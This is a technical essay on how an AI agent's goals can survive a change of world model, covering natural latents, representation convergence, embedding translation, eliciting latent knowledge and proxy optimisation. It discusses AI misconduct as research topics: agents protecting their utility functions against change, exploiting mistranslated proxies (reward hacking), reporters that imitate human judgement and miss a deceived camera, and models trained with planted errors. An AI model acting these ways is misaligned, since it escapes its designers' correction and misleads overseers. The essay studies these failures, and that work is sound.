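*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one model must be recoverable from another. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models assign the same probabilities to two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model also has a latent variable, which the agent does not observe but uses to explain its observations. In an ontological crisis, Alice's model would be the old one and Bob's the new one.

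The theory uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

1. Mediation. Once Λ is known, each observation gives no further information about the other.
2. Redundancy. Either observation on its own is enough to determine Λ.

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. One can measure it in any part of the container, and two distant parts have almost nothing else in common.

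The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Any information that the two observations share must pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent is shared information, because either observation reveals it. There is therefore a function *f* from Bob's latent to Alice's, and the agent can give each value of the new latent the utility of the old value it corresponds to:

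$$U_1(\Lambda_B)=U_0\big(f(\Lambda_B)\big)$$

The observations determine *f*, so *f* can't swap two values the way de Blanc's map could. But the theorem doesn't help with the diamond in the sealed box, because no reading reveals the diamond, so "diamond" is not redundant.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants her mediating latent to be recoverable from any mediating latent that Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

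Their numerical example is a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Suppose an agent's old model contains only the side that won the first batch, while its new model contains the exact bias. The bias mediates perfectly. The winning side is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same winner unless the coin is close to fair. After seeing the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first winner is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem then limits how uncertain the old concept can be for someone who knows the new one:

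$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}=0+2\times0.058\approx0.12\text{ bits}$$

A goal about the winning side would therefore carry over almost intact, but a goal about the exact bias would not carry over in the opposite direction, because knowing that heads won doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

The winning side is not a natural latent, because the two batches have more in common than which side won. An agent needs only a redundant old concept and a new model whose latent mediates to carry a goal forward.

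### When the conditions hold only roughly

Small errors in mediation and redundancy do limited damage because they add up in the bound, but small disagreements about the observations can do much more. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A data line receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the line works and outputs a copy of the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

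These two sets of predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's contains nothing. If an agent switched from Alice's model to Bob's, a goal about the message that both ends share would have nothing to refer to.

Some commenters doubt that this is a flaw in the theory, because a short paper with decisive evidence can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and perhaps a small update should sometimes change an agent's concepts too. That may be right for science, but it weakens the guarantee for goals. An agent usually replaces its world model because the new one predicts better, so the two models must predict some observations differently. The theorem is safest to apply to goals about the parts of the world that the old model already predicted well.

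Noise can also prevent two variables from having an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which one variable is a random bit and the other is a copy of it, except that a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time. The two variables share 0.955 bits of information, but an exact natural latent would require an informative quantity that can be computed with certainty from the first variable alone and also from the second alone, and no such quantity exists.

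*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can be. In one example, two people each roll the same die many times, and its bias is unknown. The bias explains everything their results have in common. But however long the runs are, someone who has seen one run could still learn about half a bit more about the bias from the other.

An error of half a bit in a concept meant to be shared may hardly matter to a goal. After a million rolls, the standard error of the estimated share of sixes is at most 0.0005, and another million rolls would reduce it to about 0.00035. An agent that wanted a fair die would rarely act differently because of that reduction. These errors measure information, and like de Blanc's mismatch, they don't reflect which differences matter to the goal.

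A goal's terms also need definite values, but observations may only narrow down the values of the latents that are easiest to test for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that wherever a good latent of this looser kind exists, a fairly good one with definite values exists too. The proof had a gap. A computer-checked proof followed in August 2026, but it allowed the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771, which later work reduced to 96. Even with the smaller factor, an error of 0.01 bits could become 0.96 bits, which is almost complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is closer to 2.

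### Natural concepts and human values

A set of observations may have many natural latents. For example, all dogs share whatever makes them dogs, but a smaller group of dogs may also share three legs and grey fur. The theorem guarantees that an agent can translate any of these concepts, but not that the agent will pick the one its designers meant.

Some things that people value may not be natural latents. Suppose an agent must operate only on patients who sincerely consent. A signed form and a recording of the conversation might be the same whether or not the patient was sincere. Neither observation then determines sincerity, so the theorem does not guarantee that a new model will represent it.

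One reply is that values needn't be natural latents themselves if they depend only on natural latents. Fairness may not be a natural latent, but the size of each slice of a cake and who received it could be. If a utility function takes only natural latents as inputs, the agent can translate each input and then apply the same function. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* takes a similarly hopeful view and presents natural latents as a way to relate a network's internal model to a human's. The reply works for the cake if the designers have already written down what counts as fair. It doesn't help with sincere consent, which may leave too little evidence, or with whether a chimpanzee is a person, where people haven't agreed on the function.

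### Whether neural networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from images and another from text. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input. A vision model's numbers for a photograph and a language model's numbers for its caption can't be compared directly, so researchers compare the relations among many inputs. For instance, they might find the ten photographs closest to a given one in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then count how many of those captions belong to those photographs. Huh and colleagues found more overlap between more capable models.

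*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores between networks can rise with network size even when the networks aren't really similar. Many measures of overall similarity increase by chance when networks compute longer lists of numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a high score.

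To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that photographs no longer match their captions. They recalculate the score many times, including the search for the best layers, and count only similarity above what shuffled data typically produce. After this correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared.

Agreement about which inputs were neighbours remained, but the models did not agree on how far away those neighbours were. Chance explains little of the agreement, since with ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, unrelated models would agree on only about 1% of them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near which others. If so, a goal that counts everything within a fixed distance of a sample diamond might change its meaning in a new model, while one that refers to the ten most similar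 objects would be more likely to keep its meaning.

Researchers still dispute whether overall similarity grows. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes their different results hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations.

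*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises the most important objection for goals, which is that two models may agree on one set of inputs and differ on another. Agreement on captioned photographs is therefore weak evidence of agreement about diamonds made of carbon-14. An average over thousands of inputs can also hide disagreement about the few that a goal depends on. Two models can even both represent an unusual case as close to "diamond" without agreeing on whether it is a diamond.

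Even a single model may have more than one version of a concept. Howe and Wingate (2026) find in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that language models can keep separate what they learn about the same thing from different forms of data, such as English and Swahili text. If an agent had two separate representations of diamonds, a translation of its goal that included only one would miss some of what the goal covers.

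### Translating embeddings without paired examples

If two models represent texts in similar ways, a program might learn to translate between them without seeing the same text in both. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a program, vec2vec, which converts embeddings from either model into a common format and then into the other model's format. For most experiments, they trained it on each model's embeddings of a million short passages, taken from a set of questions and Wikipedia answers, with no passage in both sets.

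The training combines several requirements. A second network learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec learns to produce translations that this network can't distinguish from real embeddings. Translating an embedding to the other model and back should return the original. Texts whose embeddings were similar before translation should have similar embeddings afterwards. When Jha and colleagues left out either of the last two requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

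De Blanc's method had similar requirements, but those requirements could not distinguish states with the same role, such as diamond and glass. The success of vec2vec suggests that ordinary English text has few symmetries of that kind.

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether its closest match in the target model was the embedding of the same text. There were 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia and medical texts and 800 for the tweets. These are some of the results:

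| From and to | Wikipedia texts | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 80% | 1% |

GTE and Stella are built on the same underlying language model, and their embeddings of the Wikipedia texts matched perfectly even without translation, so the other rows are a better test of translation. In those rows, translation worked well on texts like those used in training and much worse on medical records, which contain specialist terms.

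Some of these failures would not show up in a similarity score. For medical records translated from GTR to E5, the average similarity between a translation and its correct target was 0.82 out of 1, about the same as for Wikipedia texts. Yet the correct record was, on average, only the 1,414th closest to its translation. That is better than the rank of about 4,096th expected by chance, but an agent looking for a particular patient's record would nearly always get the wrong one.

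Jha and colleagues also used the medical records to test rare concepts. They compared each translated record with 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether any of the ten closest applied to the patient. At least one did for 9% to 36% of records translated between models with different underlying language models, compared with 76% to 100% for untranslated embeddings. Translation preserved some information about diseases that never appeared in vec2vec's training data, but much was lost.

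None of the tests covered contested concepts. A program can match one model's embedding of a text about consent to another model's embedding of the same text, even if the two models would classify borderline cases between consent and pressure differently. The embeddings also come from models of human language, so they already reflect the concepts people use. If an agent had learned physics from sensor data, its new model might share less structure with its old one.

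Training also needs a lot of data. With one million embeddings from GTR, accuracy was 1% using 10,000 embeddings from GTE and 81% using 50,000. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs. An agent would need a way to recognise a good run without knowing the correct matches.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An agent may not need to locate "diamond" in its new model if it can get the model to answer questions about diamonds. The Alignment Research Center called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in a 2021 report. In the report's main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" The developers train the reporter on cases where people believe they know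 the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter could do well in training. A direct translator works out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would say after watching the video. They give different answers only when the video misleads people:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
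| A thief takes it, and the video shows an empty vault | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | Yes |

Cases like the last one would separate the two reporters, but only if the people labelling the cases know about the photograph. Otherwise, they will label the case "yes", and training will favour the human simulator. A preference for simple reporters might not help, because the direct translator has to interpret a very large predictor, which could be more complicated than guessing what a person would say.

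Later experiments show that researchers can sometimes recover a model's knowledge when its answers are wrong. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They applied linear probes, which are simple formulas that compute a score from a network's internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between prompts with truthful answers and prompts with errors, on a standard measure of how well scores separate true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

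This is encouraging because the probes did not just reproduce the models' outputs. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. The experiment doesn't show that a probe would work when nobody can check its results, or when the model's concepts differ from human ones.

### Cases that people never labelled

Research on automated ontology identification has examined what would follow if someone found an automatic method for building reporters that guaranteed two properties. The first is safety, meaning the reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may output "no" when the true answer is "yes". The second is generalisation, meaning the reporter correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case that people could not label.

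The developers could use the method repeatedly. Every new "yes" is guaranteed to be correct, so they could add it to the training data and build another reporter. Suppose people can label 600 of 1,000 cases. If the true answer is "yes" in 150 of the other 400, at most 150 rounds would find them all, and every remaining case would be a "no". This assumes that in each round the developers can find a predictor whose internal state makes at least one more case easy to answer.

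Critics find this result too good to be true, because some unlabelled cases seem to depend on human values. In one example, a surgical plan turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs work normally, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. A reporter that extends "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" to mirror images therefore has to treat the two cases differently, but its training data contained only factual answers about ordinary cases and nothing about why people care about dogs or diamonds. The method could stop before it reached such strange cases, but the critics argue that knowing where to stop requires the same understanding of human values.

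The main reply is that a reporter can leave ambiguous cases open. If a plan grinds the diamond into dust, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and a planner that accepts only a definite "yes" will choose another plan. People can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether each possible arrangement of molecules is a person. The ELK report considered only questions with unambiguous answers.

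A related reply is to question the assumption that the developers can always find another useful predictor. This assumption is plausible for factual questions but doubtful for those that depend on values. The surprising conclusion may therefore be evidence against the assumption rather than against automatic methods in general.

These replies seem to show that the argument doesn't rule out a useful method, and its proponents accept that they have no formal proof of impossibility. But the mirror-image dog remains a problem, because a reporter trained by people who don't know the chemistry might report with high confidence that the dog is healthy, even though someone who knows the chemistry would not call the case ambiguous. The mistake would be revealed if someone thought to ask whether the dog will be able to eat.

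Repeated use also requires the safety guarantee to be almost perfect. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong "yes", the chance of at least one in 150 rounds would be about 78%. Every later reporter would then train on that wrong answer as if it were correct.

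## What translation errors do to a goal that is acted on

A wrong translation does no harm until an agent acts on it. What matters then is whether the goal is stable, meaning that it ranks the same outcomes in the same order before and after the change of ontology. These outcomes are ways the world could turn out, not states of either model, so a goal can be stable even if every term in it changes. If the agent also has to choose between gambles, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities must stay the same.

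An agent's goal can change even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a robot in 2005 had the goal of sending a probe to every planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. If the robot adopted the new definition without rewording its goal, it would cancel the probe to Pluto. To keep its original goal, it would have to change the wording to "every planet and Pluto".

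Stability constrains a goal only over outcomes that the old ontology could tell apart. If that ontology did not distinguish carbon isotopes, a perfectly stable goal about diamond can still leave open whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

### What an agent has to protect during a crisis

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will protect its utility function. An agent that can rewrite its own software judges each change by its current goals. Learning faster would serve those goals from then on, but changing the goals would direct all its later actions to some other purpose. An agent that loves books would therefore guard against any change that might make it want to burn them.

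Omohundro allows three exceptions. The utility function might refer to its own stored copy, it might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile, or the agent might benefit from visibly committing to retaliate against anyone who harms it.

During an ontological crisis, an agent has no working utility function to judge rewrites with. It can still protect what it would need for a good translation, such as its old model, the examples it learned its terms from, and a way to reach its designers. But it has a reason to do so only if it treats the right translation as something it still has to discover.

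Omohundro also expects agents to clarify their goals before they modify themselves, since those goals may be hard to find in the complicated code their designers wrote. Clarifying them helps only when the code contains the answer, which it wouldn't for carbon-14.

Once the agent has picked a translation, it has a working utility function again, and Omohundro's argument applies in full. The agent would then defend a mistaken translation as firmly as a correct one, so designers have the best chance of correcting the translation before the agent commits to it.

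An agent that keeps revising its translation instead of settling on one can also waste resources. Omohundro describes a similar loss in someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. The agent might spend money exchanging ordinary diamond for pure carbon-12 diamond, revise its translation, and then spend more exchanging it back. Each trade looks sensible when the agent makes it. The risk of such losses gives the agent a reason to settle on a translation early, perhaps before it has enough evidence to choose well.

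### How errors add up

Matcha, the most accurate system in the 2025 anatomy test, found 93.1% of the correct matches, and 82% of those whose labels differed, according to Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues. Suppose we treat these shares as the probability of matching any one term correctly. If a goal has five terms and the errors are independent, the probability that all five matches are correct is

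$$0.931^5\approx0.70\qquad\text{or}\qquad0.82^5\approx0.37$$

The errors are probably not independent. A program that misreads the name of one bone in the hand may well misread the names of neighbouring bones. A one-to-one filter that gives a class the wrong partner also makes that partner unavailable to the class it belongs to. When errors cluster like this, a goal is more likely to contain no errors. If five terms, each with a success rate of 0.82, were always right or wrong together, all five would be right with probability 0.82, compared with only 0.10 if no two errors ever fell in the same goal.

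Designers who care about consent or fairness will write goals about them, and such terms are harder to match than "femur", so a goal's terms are not a random sample of a vocabulary. But a wrong match doesn't always ruin a goal, since matching a term to a slightly too narrow class may lead to nearly the same choices.

Translation errors accumulate over successive changes of ontology. If each change preserves the goal with a probability of 0.70 and nobody corrects the mistakes, the goal survives five changes with a probability of about 0.17 and ten with a probability of about 0.03. Even if the agent matches each term correctly 99% of the time, a goal with five terms is more likely than not to have at least one mistranslated term after 14 changes.

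Small numerical errors are less dangerous. When each new utility is an average of old ones, as in de Blanc's method, ten translations that each add an error of at most 0.01 to any state's utility add at most 0.1 in total.

A chain of comorphisms loses nothing at all. Suppose one comorphism, with maps α₁ and β₁, leads from the first logic to the second, and another, with maps α₂ and β₂, leads from the second to the third. For any structure *M″* of the third logic,

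$$M''\models\alpha_2(\alpha_1(\varphi))\iff\beta_2(M'')\models\alpha_1(\varphi)\iff\beta_1(\beta_2(M''))\models\varphi$$

Composing the two translations therefore gives another comorphism, as does composing a chain of a hundred. If every translation in the chain is faithful, the whole chain is too, because a conclusion follows after each step exactly when it followed before. But the chain also preserves mistakes, so if the first translation maps "carbon" to nitrogen, every later one will preserve a goal about nitrogen.

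An agent without such guarantees could avoid a long chain of translations by keeping its original goal and examples and translating directly from them each time its ontology changes. It would then rely on one translation instead of ten, though the two ontologies would differ more.

Going back to the original examples can also reveal an ambiguity that a chain of translations can leave unnoticed. Suppose an agent learned "ripe" from tomatoes that were all red and soft, when its model included colour but not softness. It would take "ripe" to mean red, and it could carry that meaning into a later model that includes softness without noticing a problem. If it re-examined the original tomatoes using the later model, it would see that "soft" fits them equally well.

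### Why a search finds the errors

A mistranslated goal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines the proxy gap as an output's true value minus its proxy value. A translation with a small average gap can still be dangerous because an agent doesn't choose its plans at random.

Moissanite is a crystal of silicon and carbon that jewellers sell as a substitute for diamond. Suppose an agent's translation scores 99% of its possible plans correctly, but the other 1% are plans for making moissanite, which the translation counts as diamond. Moissanite is cheap, so these plans have the highest scores. The agent draws some plans at random and carries out the one that scores best:

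| Plans the agent compares | Chance that it makes moissanite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The translation is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of searching differs. If the translation instead undervalues a good plan, it does less harm, because the agent can take the next best one.

A proxy can mislead a search even when it is a good guide to ordinary cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt:

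| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between true acceptability and proxy score, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is about 0.88, which most people would consider excellent. But the third answer has the highest proxy score and the lowest acceptability. Average acceptability is 0.74 without optimisation, and would fall to 0.4 if a system always chose the answer with the highest score.

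The effect of translation errors depends largely on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases, named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, searching harder still helps. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options falls to zero, and further search is useless. In the worst case, the correlation becomes negative and further search does harm.

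One common safeguard is to keep an agent's behaviour statistically close to that of a trusted baseline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this can fail when extreme errors are common enough. For example, an agent might behave normally except that, one time in a million, it takes an action that the proxy wrongly scores at a billion. This adds 1,000 to its average score while barely changing its behaviour. Bounding the score prevents this problem. That is a reason for a translated goal to ask for a thousand diamonds instead of as many as possible, since a mistranslation can then make a bad plan look no better than a complete success.

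A more general result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer gives the agent a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and maximises the proxy. They call the result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold *v*, which an agent that knew nothing could exceed by acting at random. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

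$$I\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(u)\big)$$

Here *p* is the largest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The value *u* is slightly more than the agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to the true one. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables that are "yes" with probabilities *v* and *u*.

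If *v* is 0.5, *u* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure because their outcomes are long histories, and only a tiny fraction of these are acceptable. They suggest that one acceptable history might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions in case the first ones prove unattainable.

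The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People's preferences are more regular than this. Someone who wants diamonds in one vault will usually want them in another. A mistranslated goal can also be wrong in a regular way, since it may be right about every plan that doesn't involve moissanite. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about strong optimisation than as an estimate of how much an agent needs to know about its goal.

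Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on acting without any, as long as the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

How hard an agent can safely search depends on how much evidence supports its proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured this with language models. A 70-billion-parameter model compared pairs of answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller models to predict its judgements, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each small model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers and checked that choice with the large model.

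In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* measures how far optimisation moves the system from its starting behaviour, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is now the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder cannot raise this limit, and it may exploit the proxy's errors.

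In the experiments, the best true reward rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *M*. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the reward by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model about equally well, but returns from extra data diminish quickly under either formula. The small models' errors came from limited data rather than a different ontology, so the formula may not hold for translated goals. It still suggests that an agent with little evidence for its translation should search only modestly.

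### How far the benchmarks apply to an agent

The rates of 0.82 and 0.931 come from a program that matched two vocabularies written by different people. In most benchmark tests, programs see only names, definitions and the relations between terms. An agent that replaces its own world model has more information. It can run both models on the same recorded observations and check which states of the new model occur when the old one detects a diamond. It may also have a record of why it changed each part of the model. In this respect, an agent should be able to do better than the benchmark scores.

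But the benchmark programs usually have readable labels, which a learned model may lack. Without such labels, the general-purpose programs found no matches in the pharmacogenomics test. The organisers also have human-checked answers. Nobody has these for the inside of a new world model, so an agent can't calculate its own recall.

The agent's records are only a partial substitute, because they cover only situations it has already been in. Plans with unusually high scores often lead to new situations. Even if the two models agree about diamonds in 99% of past observations, the agent might choose a plan whose results fall in the other 1% or outside its experience.

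The campaign also involves no search for plans that exploit a wrong match. A program that confused diamond with moissanite would get one match out of many wrong, while an agent that acted on that match might produce only moissanite.

Some low scores reflect software faults rather than hard concepts. In the 2025 test on digital humanities vocabularies, ALIN and MDMapper crashed, and LSMatch ran but returned no matches. For these reasons, 0.82 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well an agent would translate its terms. The benchmarks are better evidence of which kinds of term cause trouble than of how often an agent would mistranslate them.

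### Acting under an uncertain translation

An agent that can't be sure it has translated its goal correctly still has to choose a plan. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed an agent's ontology and compared strategies for choosing a plan under this uncertainty, so the case for each strategy rests mostly on argument and on evidence from related problems.

Suppose the agent has three candidate translations of "diamond", with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and can carry out one of three plans. The table shows how many grams of diamond each translation would count:

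| Plan | Carbon has six protons (60%) | Carbon is only carbon-12 (30%) | Diamond is any clear, hard crystal (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make ordinary diamond | 120 | 114 | 120 | 118 |
| Make carbon-13 diamond | 150 | 0 | 150 | 105 |
| Make moissanite | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |

Ordinary diamond scores slightly lower under the second translation because about 1% of its atoms are carbon-13, and each of these also keeps its neighbours from being counted.

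An agent that trusted the most probable translation would make carbon-13 diamond, with a 30% chance that it was worthless. An agent that averaged over the translations would make moissanite, although it is 90% sure that moissanite has no value, because the least probable translation assigns such large numbers.

The agent could prevent this by rescaling each translation so that its best plan has a value of 1. Ordinary diamond would then have the highest average value, at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for carbon-13 diamond and 0.10 for moissanite. But the old goal doesn't determine how to compare a gram under one translation with a gram under another, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing this rescaling over others that could favour different plans.

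A more cautious agent would act only on plans that are better than doing nothing under every plausible translation. Here, the only such plan is to make ordinary diamond. But a single far-fetched translation, such as one in which "carbon" means nitrogen, can rule out every plan. If the agent instead became too selective and excluded the correct translation, passing the test under the others would be little evidence that a plan was good.

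Research on language models somewhat supports this kind of caution. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which pessimistic scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced the harm from optimising a proxy. In one of these papers, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Models trained on similar data can share a mistake and so agree on the wrong plan. An agent that derived all its candidate translations from the same records would run the same risk.

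Asking people can help a lot when the answer would change the plan. Suppose the designers tell the agent that moissanite doesn't count as diamond. The other two translations now have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, and the best plan without asking anything else is to make ordinary diamond, which yields an average of 118 grams. If the agent also asked whether carbon-13 counts, it could make carbon-13 diamond after a "yes" and ordinary diamond after a "no". This would raise the expected yield to 138 grams, so the question is worth up to 20 grams of diamond.

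Marklund and colleagues likewise recommend that agents keep learning what their designers want, partly by asking about outcomes the agents are unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. People take time to answer and make mistakes. In the simulations with faulty users, these mistakes hurt some matching systems more than others. The designers may also never have decided whether carbon-13 counts. If so, their answer would be a new choice, and the agent should not treat it as a report of what they had always meant.

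The agent could also keep its old model and use it to judge outcomes that the new model predicts, as a commenter suggested for the coin-collecting robot. This still requires a map from the new predictions to the old model, and the search will favour outcomes that the old model wrongly rates highly. If the old model identified diamonds by their sparkle, a planner with a better model of physics could design glass that the old model would count as diamond. The old model's mistakes become easier to exploit the more the new model outperforms it.

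Another rule would allow the agent to adopt only conservative extensions, which add no conclusions in the old vocabulary. No theoretical discovery could then quietly empty the class of things the agent values. But the agent would have to reject much of science. The rule also doesn't ensure that the old words keep their referents, so the agent would still need another way to check the translation.

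The remaining strategy is to extend the old concepts from examples. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call the problem model splintering, in which features or concepts shift as the world changes. This is broader than an ontological crisis because it can happen while the agent's own model stays the same. For example, a robot that learned to recognise staff by their blue uniforms has this problem when the company switches to green.

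In the AXRP interview, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When they abandoned it, they extended the results that had relied on it into a new framework instead of discarding them all. Under concept extrapolation, an agent would do the same with its goals. The Alignment Forum sequence *Concept Extrapolation* accepts that the new situation may be extreme, such as having to define human beings in terms of quantum fields.

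An agent could start by looking for several concepts that fit all its old examples but differ on new cases. If every sample diamond was both clear and made of carbon, it would consider "clear crystal" and "carbon crystal" separately and find that moissanite fits only the first. It could then ask about moissanite, or avoid making any until it knew more. The agent would learn where it needs help, which it wouldn't by averaging over translations or trusting the most probable one.

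The drawback is that the agent can only compare concepts it has thought of, and the examples don't distinguish between concepts that fit them equally well. The agent also couldn't test by experiment whether it had extended "diamond" the way its designers would have wanted, whereas physicists could test their new framework that way.
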